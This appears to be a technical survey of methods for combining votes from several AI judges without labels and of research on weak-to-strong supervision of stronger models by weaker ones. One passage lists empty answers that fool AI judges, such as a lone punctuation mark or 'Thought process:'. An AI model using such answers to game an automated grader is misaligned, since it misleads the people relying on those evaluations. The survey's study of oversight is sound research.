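The method needs a lot of data when judges are weak. Two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of items. With 400 items, the sampling error in that figure is about 2.5 points, more than the 2-point gap between 52% and chance. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) proves an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the inverse fifth power of the judges' smallest margin over chance. Halving that margin multiplies the bound by 32, and it takes about 1,000 times as many items to bring it back down.

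### Estimating answers and accuracies together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on a medical version of the problem. Several clinicians record the same fact about a patient, some of them make mistakes, and nobody knows the true answer. If the true answers were known, it would be easy to count each clinician's errors. If the error rates were known, it would be easy to calculate how probable each answer is. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between the two:

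1. Start with a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as true and estimate how often each judge gives each answer when each answer is correct.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
4. Return to step 2, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

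Suppose the current estimates of the judges' accuracy are 90%, 80% and 70%, and judge 1 votes for A while the other two vote for B. The odds that A is better are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 0.96 to 1, a probability of 49%. In the next round, this item counts as 0.49 of a right answer for judge 1 and 0.51 for each of the others. The method relies on independence in step 3, when it multiplies the judges' separate odds.

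*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach from people to small programs. An expert writes labelling functions instead of labelling examples by hand, and each function labels some examples and abstains on the rest. If the task is to find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one function might look up the pair in a database and another might search for the word "causes". In the basic model, each function has one probability of giving a label and another of being right when it does, and errors are independent given the true label. The method chooses the probabilities that best fit the functions' outputs on unlabelled text, then uses them to produce pseudolabels for training an ordinary classifier.

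Ratner and colleagues prove that the unlabelled data this method needs grows with the target accuracy at the same rate as the labelled data needed in ordinary training. The theorem requires the functions' outputs to follow the assumed model and to contain everything that the classifier's features could reveal about the label. On three text-extraction tasks, the method raised F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 2.34 points compared with trying the functions in a fixed order and using the label from the first one that applied.

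The researchers present data programming as a relative of co-training that needs no labelled examples and allows more than two views. They found that experts often write functions that depend on one another, so they let the expert declare, for example, that two functions are near-duplicates or that one corrects the other's mistakes. Declaring these dependencies raised F1 by 2.3 points in finding disease names. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned the method into a general tool. On average, its models performed within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

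### When the hidden variable is a shared bias

These methods fit a hidden variable that would make the votes independent once it is held fixed, and treat that variable as the truth, which is never observed. If some judges share a bias, the variable that fits best may be closer to the bias than to the truth.

Suppose the same three judges are still right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but judges 2 and 3 both favour longer responses. They are now both wrong on 15% of items instead of 6%, which gives their errors a phi of 0.49. Judge 1's errors remain independent of theirs, so judge 1 still agrees with them on 74% and 66% of items. But judges 2 and 3 now agree with each other on 80% of items instead of 62%, which raises m23 from 0.24 to 0.60. The formula now gives a1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60) = 0.51.

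| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Log-odds weight from inferred accuracy | 1.11 | 3.64 | 1.49 |

Judge 1, the best judge, now ranks last because it loses credit for disagreeing with the pair when the pair is wrong. Judge 2's weight is larger than the other two weights combined, so the weighted vote always matches judge 2's vote and is right 80% of the time. An unweighted majority would be right 83% of the time, and judge 1 alone 90%. When the pair outvotes judge 1, the weights imply a 98% chance that the pair is right, but the true figure is 33%.

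More data would not help, because three independent judges with accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82% would produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as these judges do. The EM algorithm's model would fit the votes perfectly with those wrong accuracies and less well with the true ones, which under independence imply that judges 2 and 3 agree on only 62% of items.

Adding a fourth judge can reveal that the judges are not all independent. If they were, the products m12·m34, m13·m24 and m14·m23 would be equal. With a fourth judge who is independent and right 80% of the time, they are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.29. But the votes would fit equally well if judges 1 and 4 shared a bias and judges 2 and 3 were independent. Adding more independent judges does not resolve this, because the votes always fit a second explanation in which judges 2 and 3 are independent and all the others share errors. Choosing between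 the two explanations requires an outside assumption, such as that shared errors are uncommon, or an expert's knowledge of which sources are related.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to panels of small language models. On two sets of paired responses, where people had chosen the better or the safer one, the method was right about 55% of the time, while a simple majority was right 70% of the time. It beat the majority by 4 points at spotting toxic comments and by 10 at comparing summaries. A shared bias would explain the two failures, but the researchers did not trace their cause.

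### Modelling the links between votes

The alternative is to include the dependence in the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let Jj be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if the vote is "no". When the true answer is y, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

exp( Σ hj(y)·Jj + Σ Wjk(y)·Jj·Jk ),

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number hj(y) sets how strongly judge j leans towards "yes" when the truth is y and the other votes are fixed. The coupling Wjk(y) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. With every coupling at zero, the votes are independent given the truth.

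The best rule compares the probability of the votes under each answer. The logarithm of that ratio is

constant + Σ [hj(1) − hj(0)]·Jj + Σ [Wjk(1) − Wjk(0)]·Jj·Jk.

If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the last sum vanishes and the best rule is a linear weighted vote, in which each judge's vote adds a fixed amount whatever the others do. If the couplings differ between the two answers, the products of votes remain and the rule is quadratic. Agreement between two judges then provides evidence beyond what their separate votes contribute.

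Even the linear rule generally needs different weights than it would under independence. In the example of the pair that favours longer responses, the couplings don't depend on the answer. Assuming independence gives log-odds weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. Allowing for the shared errors gives 2.20, 1.28 and 0.18, so judge 3 has almost no weight compared with judge 2. Judges 2 and 3 together can no longer outvote judge 1, and accuracy rises to 90%.

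Balasubramanian and colleagues give a three-judge example in which ignoring the dependence between judges reverses the conclusion. Judge 1 votes "no" and judges 2 and 3 vote "yes". A calculation that uses each judge's correct error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is "yes". Under the true model, the probability is 3.8%, because judges 2 and 3 hardly ever vote "yes" together, and when they do, the answer is nearly always "no".

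The example proves that such reversals are possible, but its panel is unusual. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong most of the time, and this pattern of votes appears on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the best rule is right on 86% of items and the rule that assumes independence is right on 84%.

### Panels of unlimited size

Two theorems in the same paper show that assuming independence can still reduce accuracy no matter how many judges vote. In the first, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, so a single vote carries no information. But when the answer is "yes", the judges cluster. In one example, about 93% of a large panel vote the same way, with "yes" and "no" majorities equally likely. When the answer is "no", the panel splits roughly evenly. A rule that assumes independence gives the votes no weight and always picks the answer that was more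 likely beforehand, whereas a rule based only on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

The second theorem covers judges who are individually better than chance. Suppose that on items whose true answer is "no", 75% of a large panel vote "no". On 90% of the items whose true answer is "yes", 93% of the panel vote "yes", but on the other 10%, 93% vote "no". The rule that assumes independence treats a 93% vote for "no" as overwhelming evidence for "no", so it gets those items wrong however many judges there are. The best rule answers "yes" on those items, because a true "no" never produces so large a majority for "no".

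Both theorems assume that the user knows how votes depend on the truth. In the second example, someone with only unlabelled votes would find three groups of items, on which 93%, 25% and 7% of judges vote "yes", but could not tell from the votes that the 93% and 7% groups have the same true answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the ideal rule, not the procedure that estimates it from data.

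A similar result has been proved for latent-factor models, in which a hidden factor affects all the votes in addition to the true answer. If this factor is weak and independent of the true answer, its effect is close to that of an Ising model whose couplings are the same whichever answer is true. A weighted vote with corrected weights should therefore be nearly optimal.

### Results with six judges

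Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the models with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. An EM algorithm fitted the models without labels. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 trials.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
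| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains from the same votes are large but hard to interpret. The researchers tuned the methods' settings by hand for best performance, which someone without labels could not do. They also don't compare the results with the best single judge, which often matches or beats a panel.

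The richer models also need more judges and more data. With separate couplings, a model of six judges has 43 parameters to estimate, compared with 13 under independence. Three judges can produce only eight patterns of votes, too few to determine even the ten parameters of the model with shared couplings. Somebody with a three-judge panel would have to know the couplings in advance or learn them from labelled items.

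### Separating quality from other shared influences

CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, looks for several hidden variables at once. One is the quality of the response, and the others are confounders, influences such as length or style that move many judges' scores for reasons other than quality. For numerical scores, the method works in three steps:

1. Calculate how closely each pair of judges' scores are related when the other judges' scores are held fixed.
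2. Divide these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality, and weight the judges by how closely they follow it.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a second version divides the judges into three groups, with no direct links between the groups. It then extends the idea behind the triplet method to two hidden variables, quality and one confounder.

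The third step assumes that quality affects the judges' scores more strongly than any confounder. If length affected them more, the method would identify length as quality. When this assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly. The second option would not distinguish quality from a bias that all the judges share.

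The tests of CARE covered 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The version for numerical scores had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks, 3% to 25% below the best competing method on each. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. A simple average was already much better than the majority vote there, and CARE improved on the average by 9%. The version for yes-or-no verdicts beat all seven competing methods on five of the six other tasks, by 1 to 10 points. The version for numerical scores did worse than a simple majority vote on three of those tasks, so choosing the wrong version can reduce accuracy.

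Although CARE is meant to work without gold labels, the researchers chose its settings using labels for 15% of each dataset. That is 750 labels for a set of 5,000 items, enough to measure each judge's accuracy directly.

Some of the hidden factors corresponded to recognisable biases. In scores for academic peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the review. CARE also accepted fewer of the empty answers that fool AI judges, such as a lone punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". By majority vote, the judges accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the kind. CARE accepted no answers of two kinds, but 37% to 50% of answers of the other four kinds.

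### Kohli's test of better voting rules

Kohli tried three alternatives to majority voting on his panel of nine judges. One of them, Dawid and Skene's method, used no gold labels. The other two used gold labels from part of the data to weight the judges' votes on the rest. One based the weights on each judge's accuracy, and the other on the correlations between judges' errors. The table gives the percentage of items each rule got right.

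| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Kohli measured these gains against the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Dawid and Skene's method closed 10.5% of that gap on AlphaNLI, and neither it nor the accuracy weights closed more on any other benchmark. The weights based on correlations closed 20.6% on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points less accurate on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers them unstable and excludes them from his headline figure, that at most 11% of the gap was closed.

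He argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel with 2.2 effective votes, and that CARE would face the same limit. This doesn't follow from the effective number of votes, which is calculated as if all the judges counted equally. The three judges in the example with a biased pair have 2.3 effective votes, yet better weights raise their accuracy from 83% to 90%.

Weights helped there because one judge was much better than the others and had independent errors. Each of Kohli's judges was right on 64% to 72% of MNLI items, and their errors were correlated across the whole panel. The majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge was right on 229 of these. To correct those 229, a rule would have to identify which dissenter to trust on each item, but fixed weights favour the same judges every time.

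Kohli tested neither CARE nor the Ising model, so his results don't directly contradict the gains that the other researchers report. Zhao and colleagues' panels mixed models of very different sizes, which probably made weighting more useful. The gains with the Ising model are harder to reconcile with his results, because those judges were closer in ability to his. Running all the methods on the same votes, and comparing them with the best single judge, would show how much the results depend on the task and the panel.

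### An error that every judge shares

Modelling dependence can correct double counting and overconfidence without changing any verdict. In the 85/20 panel, for example, the judges usually fail on the fifth of items that contain a trap. Suppose its nine judges split seven to two. If they were independent, with the same average accuracy of 72%, the majority would be right with probability 99%. A model that includes the traps gives the correct probability, 77%. The majority's answer is still the more probable one, as it is for every other possible split, so majority vote is the best rule for this panel and its accuracy stays at 80%.

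Even the corrected confidence depends on knowing about the traps. On a trap, about 80% of the judges vote for the wrong answer. The same votes could come from a slightly harder item on which the opposite answer was true and each judge was right 80% of the time. A panel with no traps, whose judges were right 85% of the time on most items and 80% on the rest, would therefore produce each pattern of votes exactly as often as the 85/20 panel, but its majority would be right on 99% of items instead of 80%. The votes alone could not distinguish the two panels, however many items they judged, but checking the votes against a modest number of known answers would.

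## Training a strong student on a weak supervisor with similar pretraining

Blum and Mitchell showed that a rule that is right on only 58% of pages can train a nearly perfect classifier if the rule's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's input. AI developers hope for something similar with language models, because if people can't reliably check what the most capable models do, a weaker supervisor will have to train a stronger student. But two language models usually learn from much the same text before either is trained on the task, so the student may detect whatever caused the supervisor's errors and learn to make the same errors.

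### The experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting small language models stand in for human supervisors. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels (that is, train it further on one task) and use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on these pseudolabels.
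3. Fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (large model with true labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on true labels 80%, and the student 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

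Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for reward models, which predict which of several responses people will prefer. These students usually recovered only about 10%.

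The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if both sometimes gave the same wrong answer. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen all the pseudolabels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. Burns and colleagues expected that, with unlimited data, a student trained plainly on the pseudolabels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate.

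Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's own answers being better than the labels, so it doesn't prevent mistakes that the student would make anyway.

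All the models in these experiments had the same general architecture and the same pretraining dataset as GPT-4. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the pretraining text probably contained people's answers to similar questions, so the student may have needed little help to answer well. A future superhuman model might have to apply knowledge that no person ever wrote down. Second, a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, including their mistakes. GPT-4 had not been comparably trained to predict the answers of small language models.

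They also tested whether the kind of supervisor error matters, using simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features. Some supervisors used only part of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly. Others gave true labels with random errors added. The results suggested that students gain more from a supervisor whose errors are harder to imitate.

### How correct labels can outweigh wrong ones

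In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) work out when a student corrects its supervisor's labels. They treat the supervisor as a fixed function that labels some items, rightly or wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Each item has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student is robust at an item if it gives the item and all its neighbours the same answer.

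Their main assumption is a form of expansion, the property that lets labels spread between views in co-training. Within one true class, the items the supervisor has labelled divide into correctly labelled and wrongly labelled ones. The class expands with constants c and q if, for every set containing a share s > q of the correctly labelled items, at least a share c·s of the wrongly labelled items have a neighbour in that set.

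Suppose c is 0.8 and a robust student gives the right answer on 95% of the correctly labelled items. At least 76% of the wrongly labelled items are neighbours of items it gets right, so it gets those right too. A robust student therefore can't repeat most of the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many of the correctly labelled items wrong.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate on the items it labels in this class, which must be below one half, and d the rate at which the student disagrees with those labels. If the student is robust everywhere and doesn't disagree too often, the theorem on pseudolabel correction gives

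student's error rate ≤ d + α · (1 − 3c/2).

With α at 20%, c at 0.8 and d at 18%, the student is wrong on at most 14% of these items. Without expansion, the only guarantee would be α + d, or 38%. If the student isn't robust at some items, the bound rises by their share multiplied by 2α/(1 − 2α). Another version of the theorem covers a student that gives most items the same answer it gives most of their neighbours, which is more realistic for a language model.

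A second theorem covers the items on which the supervisor abstained. It assumes that these expand both to the correctly labelled items and to the wrongly labelled ones. For a robust student that fits the pseudolabels well enough,

error rate on unlabelled items ≤ max[ q, (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)) ].

### Independent views as a special case

Co-training with independent views satisfies these assumptions perfectly, with c = 1 and q = 0. Suppose the supervisor reads the words on a web page and the student reads only the text of links to it. Two pages are neighbours if their link texts are identical. The student can't tell neighbours apart, so it is robust everywhere.

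If the views are independent given the label, a course page's links are unrelated to whether the supervisor labelled it correctly, labelled it wrongly or abstained. Any set of link texts that makes up 30% of the unlabelled course pages therefore also makes up 30% of the correctly labelled ones and 30% of the wrongly labelled ones. The same holds for every other percentage, however small, so c is 1 and q is 0. The bound becomes

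(d − α) / (1 − 2α).

Under independence, this is also the student's exact error rate. If the student is wrong on a share e of course pages, it disagrees with the supervisor whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

d = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α = α + e(1 − 2α).

Solving for e gives the formula above. This is Blum and Mitchell's reduction to random label noise, applied to one class at a time. (For the "handouts" rule, α falls below one half only after the learner has rebalanced the labels.)

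The guarantee weakens quickly as the data move away from independence. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the items it labels and the student disagrees with it on 23%, the bound is 5% when c is 1, about 15% when c is 0.8 and 43% when c is 0.5.

Lang and colleagues estimated c on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", called it negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and abstained if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier that used the internal features of a pretrained language model. The table gives the results for reviews that the rule labelled. The student's error rate is from the worst of five training runs.

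| | Estimated c | Rule's error rate | Bound on student's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes where expansion was high, but made no net corrections where it was low. On reviews in which the two words appeared equally often, it misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, although the rule had labeled no such reviews. These results fit the theory, but two classes in one dataset are little evidence for a general relationship. The estimates of c could also be too high, because Lang and colleagues could check only a sample of the sets that have to expand. Checking also requires true labels to separate the rule's correct labels from its wrong ones.

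The outcome depends on the student's features as well as on the rule. A student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match the rule's label on every review that contains either word, including the reviews the rule mislabels.

### A shortcut that both models know

A shortcut is a feature that usually goes with the right answer without determining it, as length might when a judge compares two responses. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to yes-or-no items 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The supervisor follows the shortcut with probability L. Otherwise, it gives the true answer 90% of the time and makes random errors the other 10%. The student can recognise both the shortcut and the true answer. With unlimited data, it learns the supervisor's most common label for each combination of the two.

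Where the shortcut is right, most of the supervisor's labels are right too. On the 20% of items where the shortcut is wrong, a label is right only if the supervisor ignores the shortcut and makes no random error, which has a probability of

0.9 × (1 − L).

This is above one half only if L is below 4/9. In that case the student learns the truth and is right on every item, but if L is above 4/9, it learns to follow the shortcut and is right on 80% of items. The supervisor's accuracy is 90% minus a tenth of L, or about 86% at the threshold, so when L is just above 4/9 the student is about six percentage points less accurate than its supervisor.

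| | L = 0 | L = 0.4 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 90% | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| Student that recognises both | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Student that recognises only the true answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student that recognises only the shortcut | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A student that can't detect the shortcut is always right, even if the supervisor relies entirely on it. The supervisor's mistakes are random noise to that student, just as the "handouts" rule's mistakes are to a classifier that uses only links. A student that detects only the shortcut can be at most 80% accurate. Pretraining can therefore help by teaching the student to recognise the true answer and harm by teaching it to recognise the shortcut.

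The supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of which will happen. As L rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the supervisor's accuracy falls by one point, while that of the student that recognises both falls by 20 points.

More unlabelled data doesn't help a student above the threshold and can make it worse. Suppose pretraining gives the student a head start worth 20 correct labels on the items where the shortcut is wrong. At L = 0.5, the supervisor labels 55% of those items wrongly and 45% correctly, so wrong labels outnumber correct ones by one for every ten such items. This surplus cancels the head start after about 200 such items, or 1,000 items of all kinds. The student gives the true answer until then and follows the shortcut afterwards. This could produce the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed, though other kinds of overfitting could too.

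### Only the errors that a student can represent

In the shortcut example, a mistake that the student can't represent doesn't harm it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students that predict a number using a linear function of fixed features, as when researchers train only the last layer of a pretrained model. The paper measures error as the average squared difference from the true answer.

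Any supervisor's error is then the sum of two parts, one that the student's features can reproduce and one that they can't. In the main case, which leaves out techniques that deliberately limit how closely the student fits its labels, a student with unlimited data inherits the first part in full and filters out the second:

student's error = A + inherited part,

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part,

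where A is the error the student would have if it learned from true labels. The student therefore outperforms its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A.

Equally accurate supervisors can thus have opposite effects. In one example from the paper, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. This happens if A is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. The student's error is 3 if it inherits only the smaller part and 6 if it inherits only the larger.

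Comparing several supervisors' errors with one another doesn't show how much of the error a student will inherit. Li and Cai prove that, except in special cases, even a complete set of sizes and correlations for the supervisors' errors doesn't determine whether the student inherits all of the error, none of it or something in between. The usual practice of giving the most accurate supervisors the most weight can therefore be badly wrong, because a supervisor with large errors that the student filters out may be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student inherits.

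Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, reach a similar conclusion about a supervisor trained on a small number of noisy labels. In their example, two models identify the make of a car. The supervisor relies on the car's complicated design, and the student on its simple logo. Noise in the training labels makes the supervisor misclassify some designs, but these mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos. They therefore affect the student like independent noise and average out, leaving an error proportional to the complexity of the student's features divided by the number of pseudolabels. Errors in features that both models use don't average out in this way.

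### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Someone choosing a supervisor would like to know in advance how much of its error the student will inherit. Li and Cai show that unlabelled data can't reveal this. Their example has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. Two supervisors give these answers:

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

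supervisor 2: −2u + z − v.

The true answer is u/2 + v in world A, and the same with its sign reversed in world B. The average squared errors are as follows:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, the student does worse than supervisor 1 but better than supervisor 2, and in world B the reverse is true. The best mixture of labels is five parts supervisor 1 to three parts supervisor 2 in world A, and three to five in world B. Yet the items, both supervisors' answers and the students trained on them are identical in the two worlds. Any method that uses no true labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps in one of the worlds, however many unlabelled items it has.

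Worlds A and B differ only in an error that both supervisors share. Moving from A to B adds u + 2v to each supervisor's error, so the difference between their answers stays the same. Disagreements between supervisors therefore can't show what their errors have in common. Similarly, a panel's votes can't show whether its hidden common factor is the truth or a shared bias.

The supervisors in this example are very poor. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.25 in either world, which is lower than the error of either supervisor or student. The example proves that unlabelled data can be insufficient, but it doesn't show that reasonable supervisors often lead to such reversals. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when they constructed supervisors with strongly structured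 errors, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no such structure. They leave open how often this happens in practice.

### Misleading backgrounds

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies shortcuts that come from unbalanced training data. Its running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals on unusual backgrounds form a minority group, and the group's share can differ between the labelled data used to train the supervisor and the unlabelled data used to train the student.

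In their model, each animal has features that determine the label, and each pretrained model also mixes in some features of the background. Suppose the supervisor mixes in four background features and the student two. If the minority share is the same in all the data and pseudolabels are plentiful, the student's error is one fifth of the supervisor's when its background features are unrelated to the supervisor's, and three fifths when both are among the supervisor's four. The student gains less when the two models represent the background more similarly.

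Unequal minority shares add to the error. When the test set is balanced and the student's background features are unrelated to the supervisor's, the supervisor's extra error is proportional to the squared difference between the minority share in the labelled data and 50%, and the student's to the squared difference between the minority shares in the unlabelled and labelled data. If the minority share is 40% in the labelled data and 10% in the unlabelled data, the squared differences are 0.01 for the supervisor and 0.09 for the student. With these shares, the student does worse than its supervisor if the groups look different enough, no matter how many pseudolabels it gets.

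The theory also shows that if the two shares are equal and pseudolabels are plentiful, the student does at least as well as its supervisor. This result assumes that both the supervisor and the student can represent the right answer, and that the supervisor errs only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. It doesn't apply to a supervisor that would keep following a shortcut no matter how much data it saw, like the one in the 4/9 example.

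Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on four image datasets with pairs drawn from five pretrained models, keeping each model's features fixed. When a supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students gained most if the unlabelled data were equally unbalanced, and gained less as the minority share rose towards one half. The supervisor stayed the same, so the smaller gains meant that the students were less accurate. The extra minority images were the kind that such a supervisor is most likely to mislabel.

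They also retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using an objective that penalises confident disagreement with a pseudolabel less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were not, part of the benefit probably came from removing minority examples, which are rarer among those the student is confident about.

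### Similar language models gain less

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between supervisor and student matters in language models. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. Before each run, they used CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond what accuracy explains, to gauge how similar the student's errors were to the supervisor's. They then trained the student with the method that rewards it for confidence in its own answers.

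Students gained much less on tasks where they already resembled the supervisor. The correlation between similarity and the gain in accuracy was −0.85, but much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since a student that starts far below its supervisor has more to learn. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant, though similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation, and that doing so would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

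The average accuracies show how much there was to gain:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Same model after training on true labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the model trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

The student was right on 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on true labels got right, so it corrected most of the mistakes it had the knowledge to correct. It was also right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute these right answers to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some may be luck, because the tasks have two possible answers and two training runs of the same model will differ on some items anyway.

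The table also implies that the supervisor and the model trained on true labels were both wrong on 10.8% of items. The supervisor was wrong on 20.8%, so the stronger model also missed about half of the items the supervisor missed. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about 14% of those items. The averages combine tasks of different difficulty, which raises the overlap. Still, a student trained on the supervisor's labels is unlikely to correct these shared mistakes.

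### What pretraining gives and what it costs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide the best evidence that pretraining helps. They took 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points during pretraining. They trained only a final layer on each version to predict which responses people find helpful or harmless, using labels from supervisors such as the much smaller Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Any difference between versions therefore came from the features learned in pretraining.

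The earliest versions did worse than their supervisors. As pretraining continued, accuracy rose past the supervisor's and then levelled off. It closely tracked how well a simple classifier trained on true labels could predict the right answer from the model's features. For one model and task, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between versions. This supports the idea that pretraining lets a student correct its supervisor's labels by giving it features that already separate right answers from wrong ones.

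Yao and colleagues explain both the rise and the levelling off with a simplified mathematical model. A student that starts from random settings in a very high-dimensional space learns almost nothing, even from true labels, because random noise overwhelms the signal. Pretraining places the student close enough to the right solution for training on the labels to move it closer. The supervisor's systematic errors limit how close it gets, even with stronger pretraining, and the theory's bound on the remaining distance grows with the square of these errors.

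Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, find a similar limit in a different model. They assume the student can already respond in several ways, called concepts, but uses them in the wrong proportions. The supervisor uses them in the right proportions but carries out each one imperfectly. Training on the supervisor's labels corrects the student's proportions but also makes it reproduce the supervisor's imperfections, so some error remains however much data is used.

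In an alternative method, label refinement, the student sees some of the supervisor's answers and writes new ones, which then serve as training labels. The student uses the examples to infer which concept the supervisor intended, rather than copying the answers directly. Because the examples are imperfect, it will sometimes infer the wrong concept, so refinement also leaves an error that more data can't remove. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would converge on the right answers in their model, but they consider it impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

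These experiments provide much more evidence about the effect of better pretraining than about the effect of shared pretraining. Yao and colleagues varied how much pretraining the student had, but not whether the supervisor had learned from the same text. Goel and colleagues compared models whose errors were similar to different degrees, but did not vary the cause of the similarity. In the theories of Li and Cai and of Liu and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether both models have features that can represent the same mistake. Shared pretraining data makes this more likely, but models trained on separate data could also learn the same shortcut.

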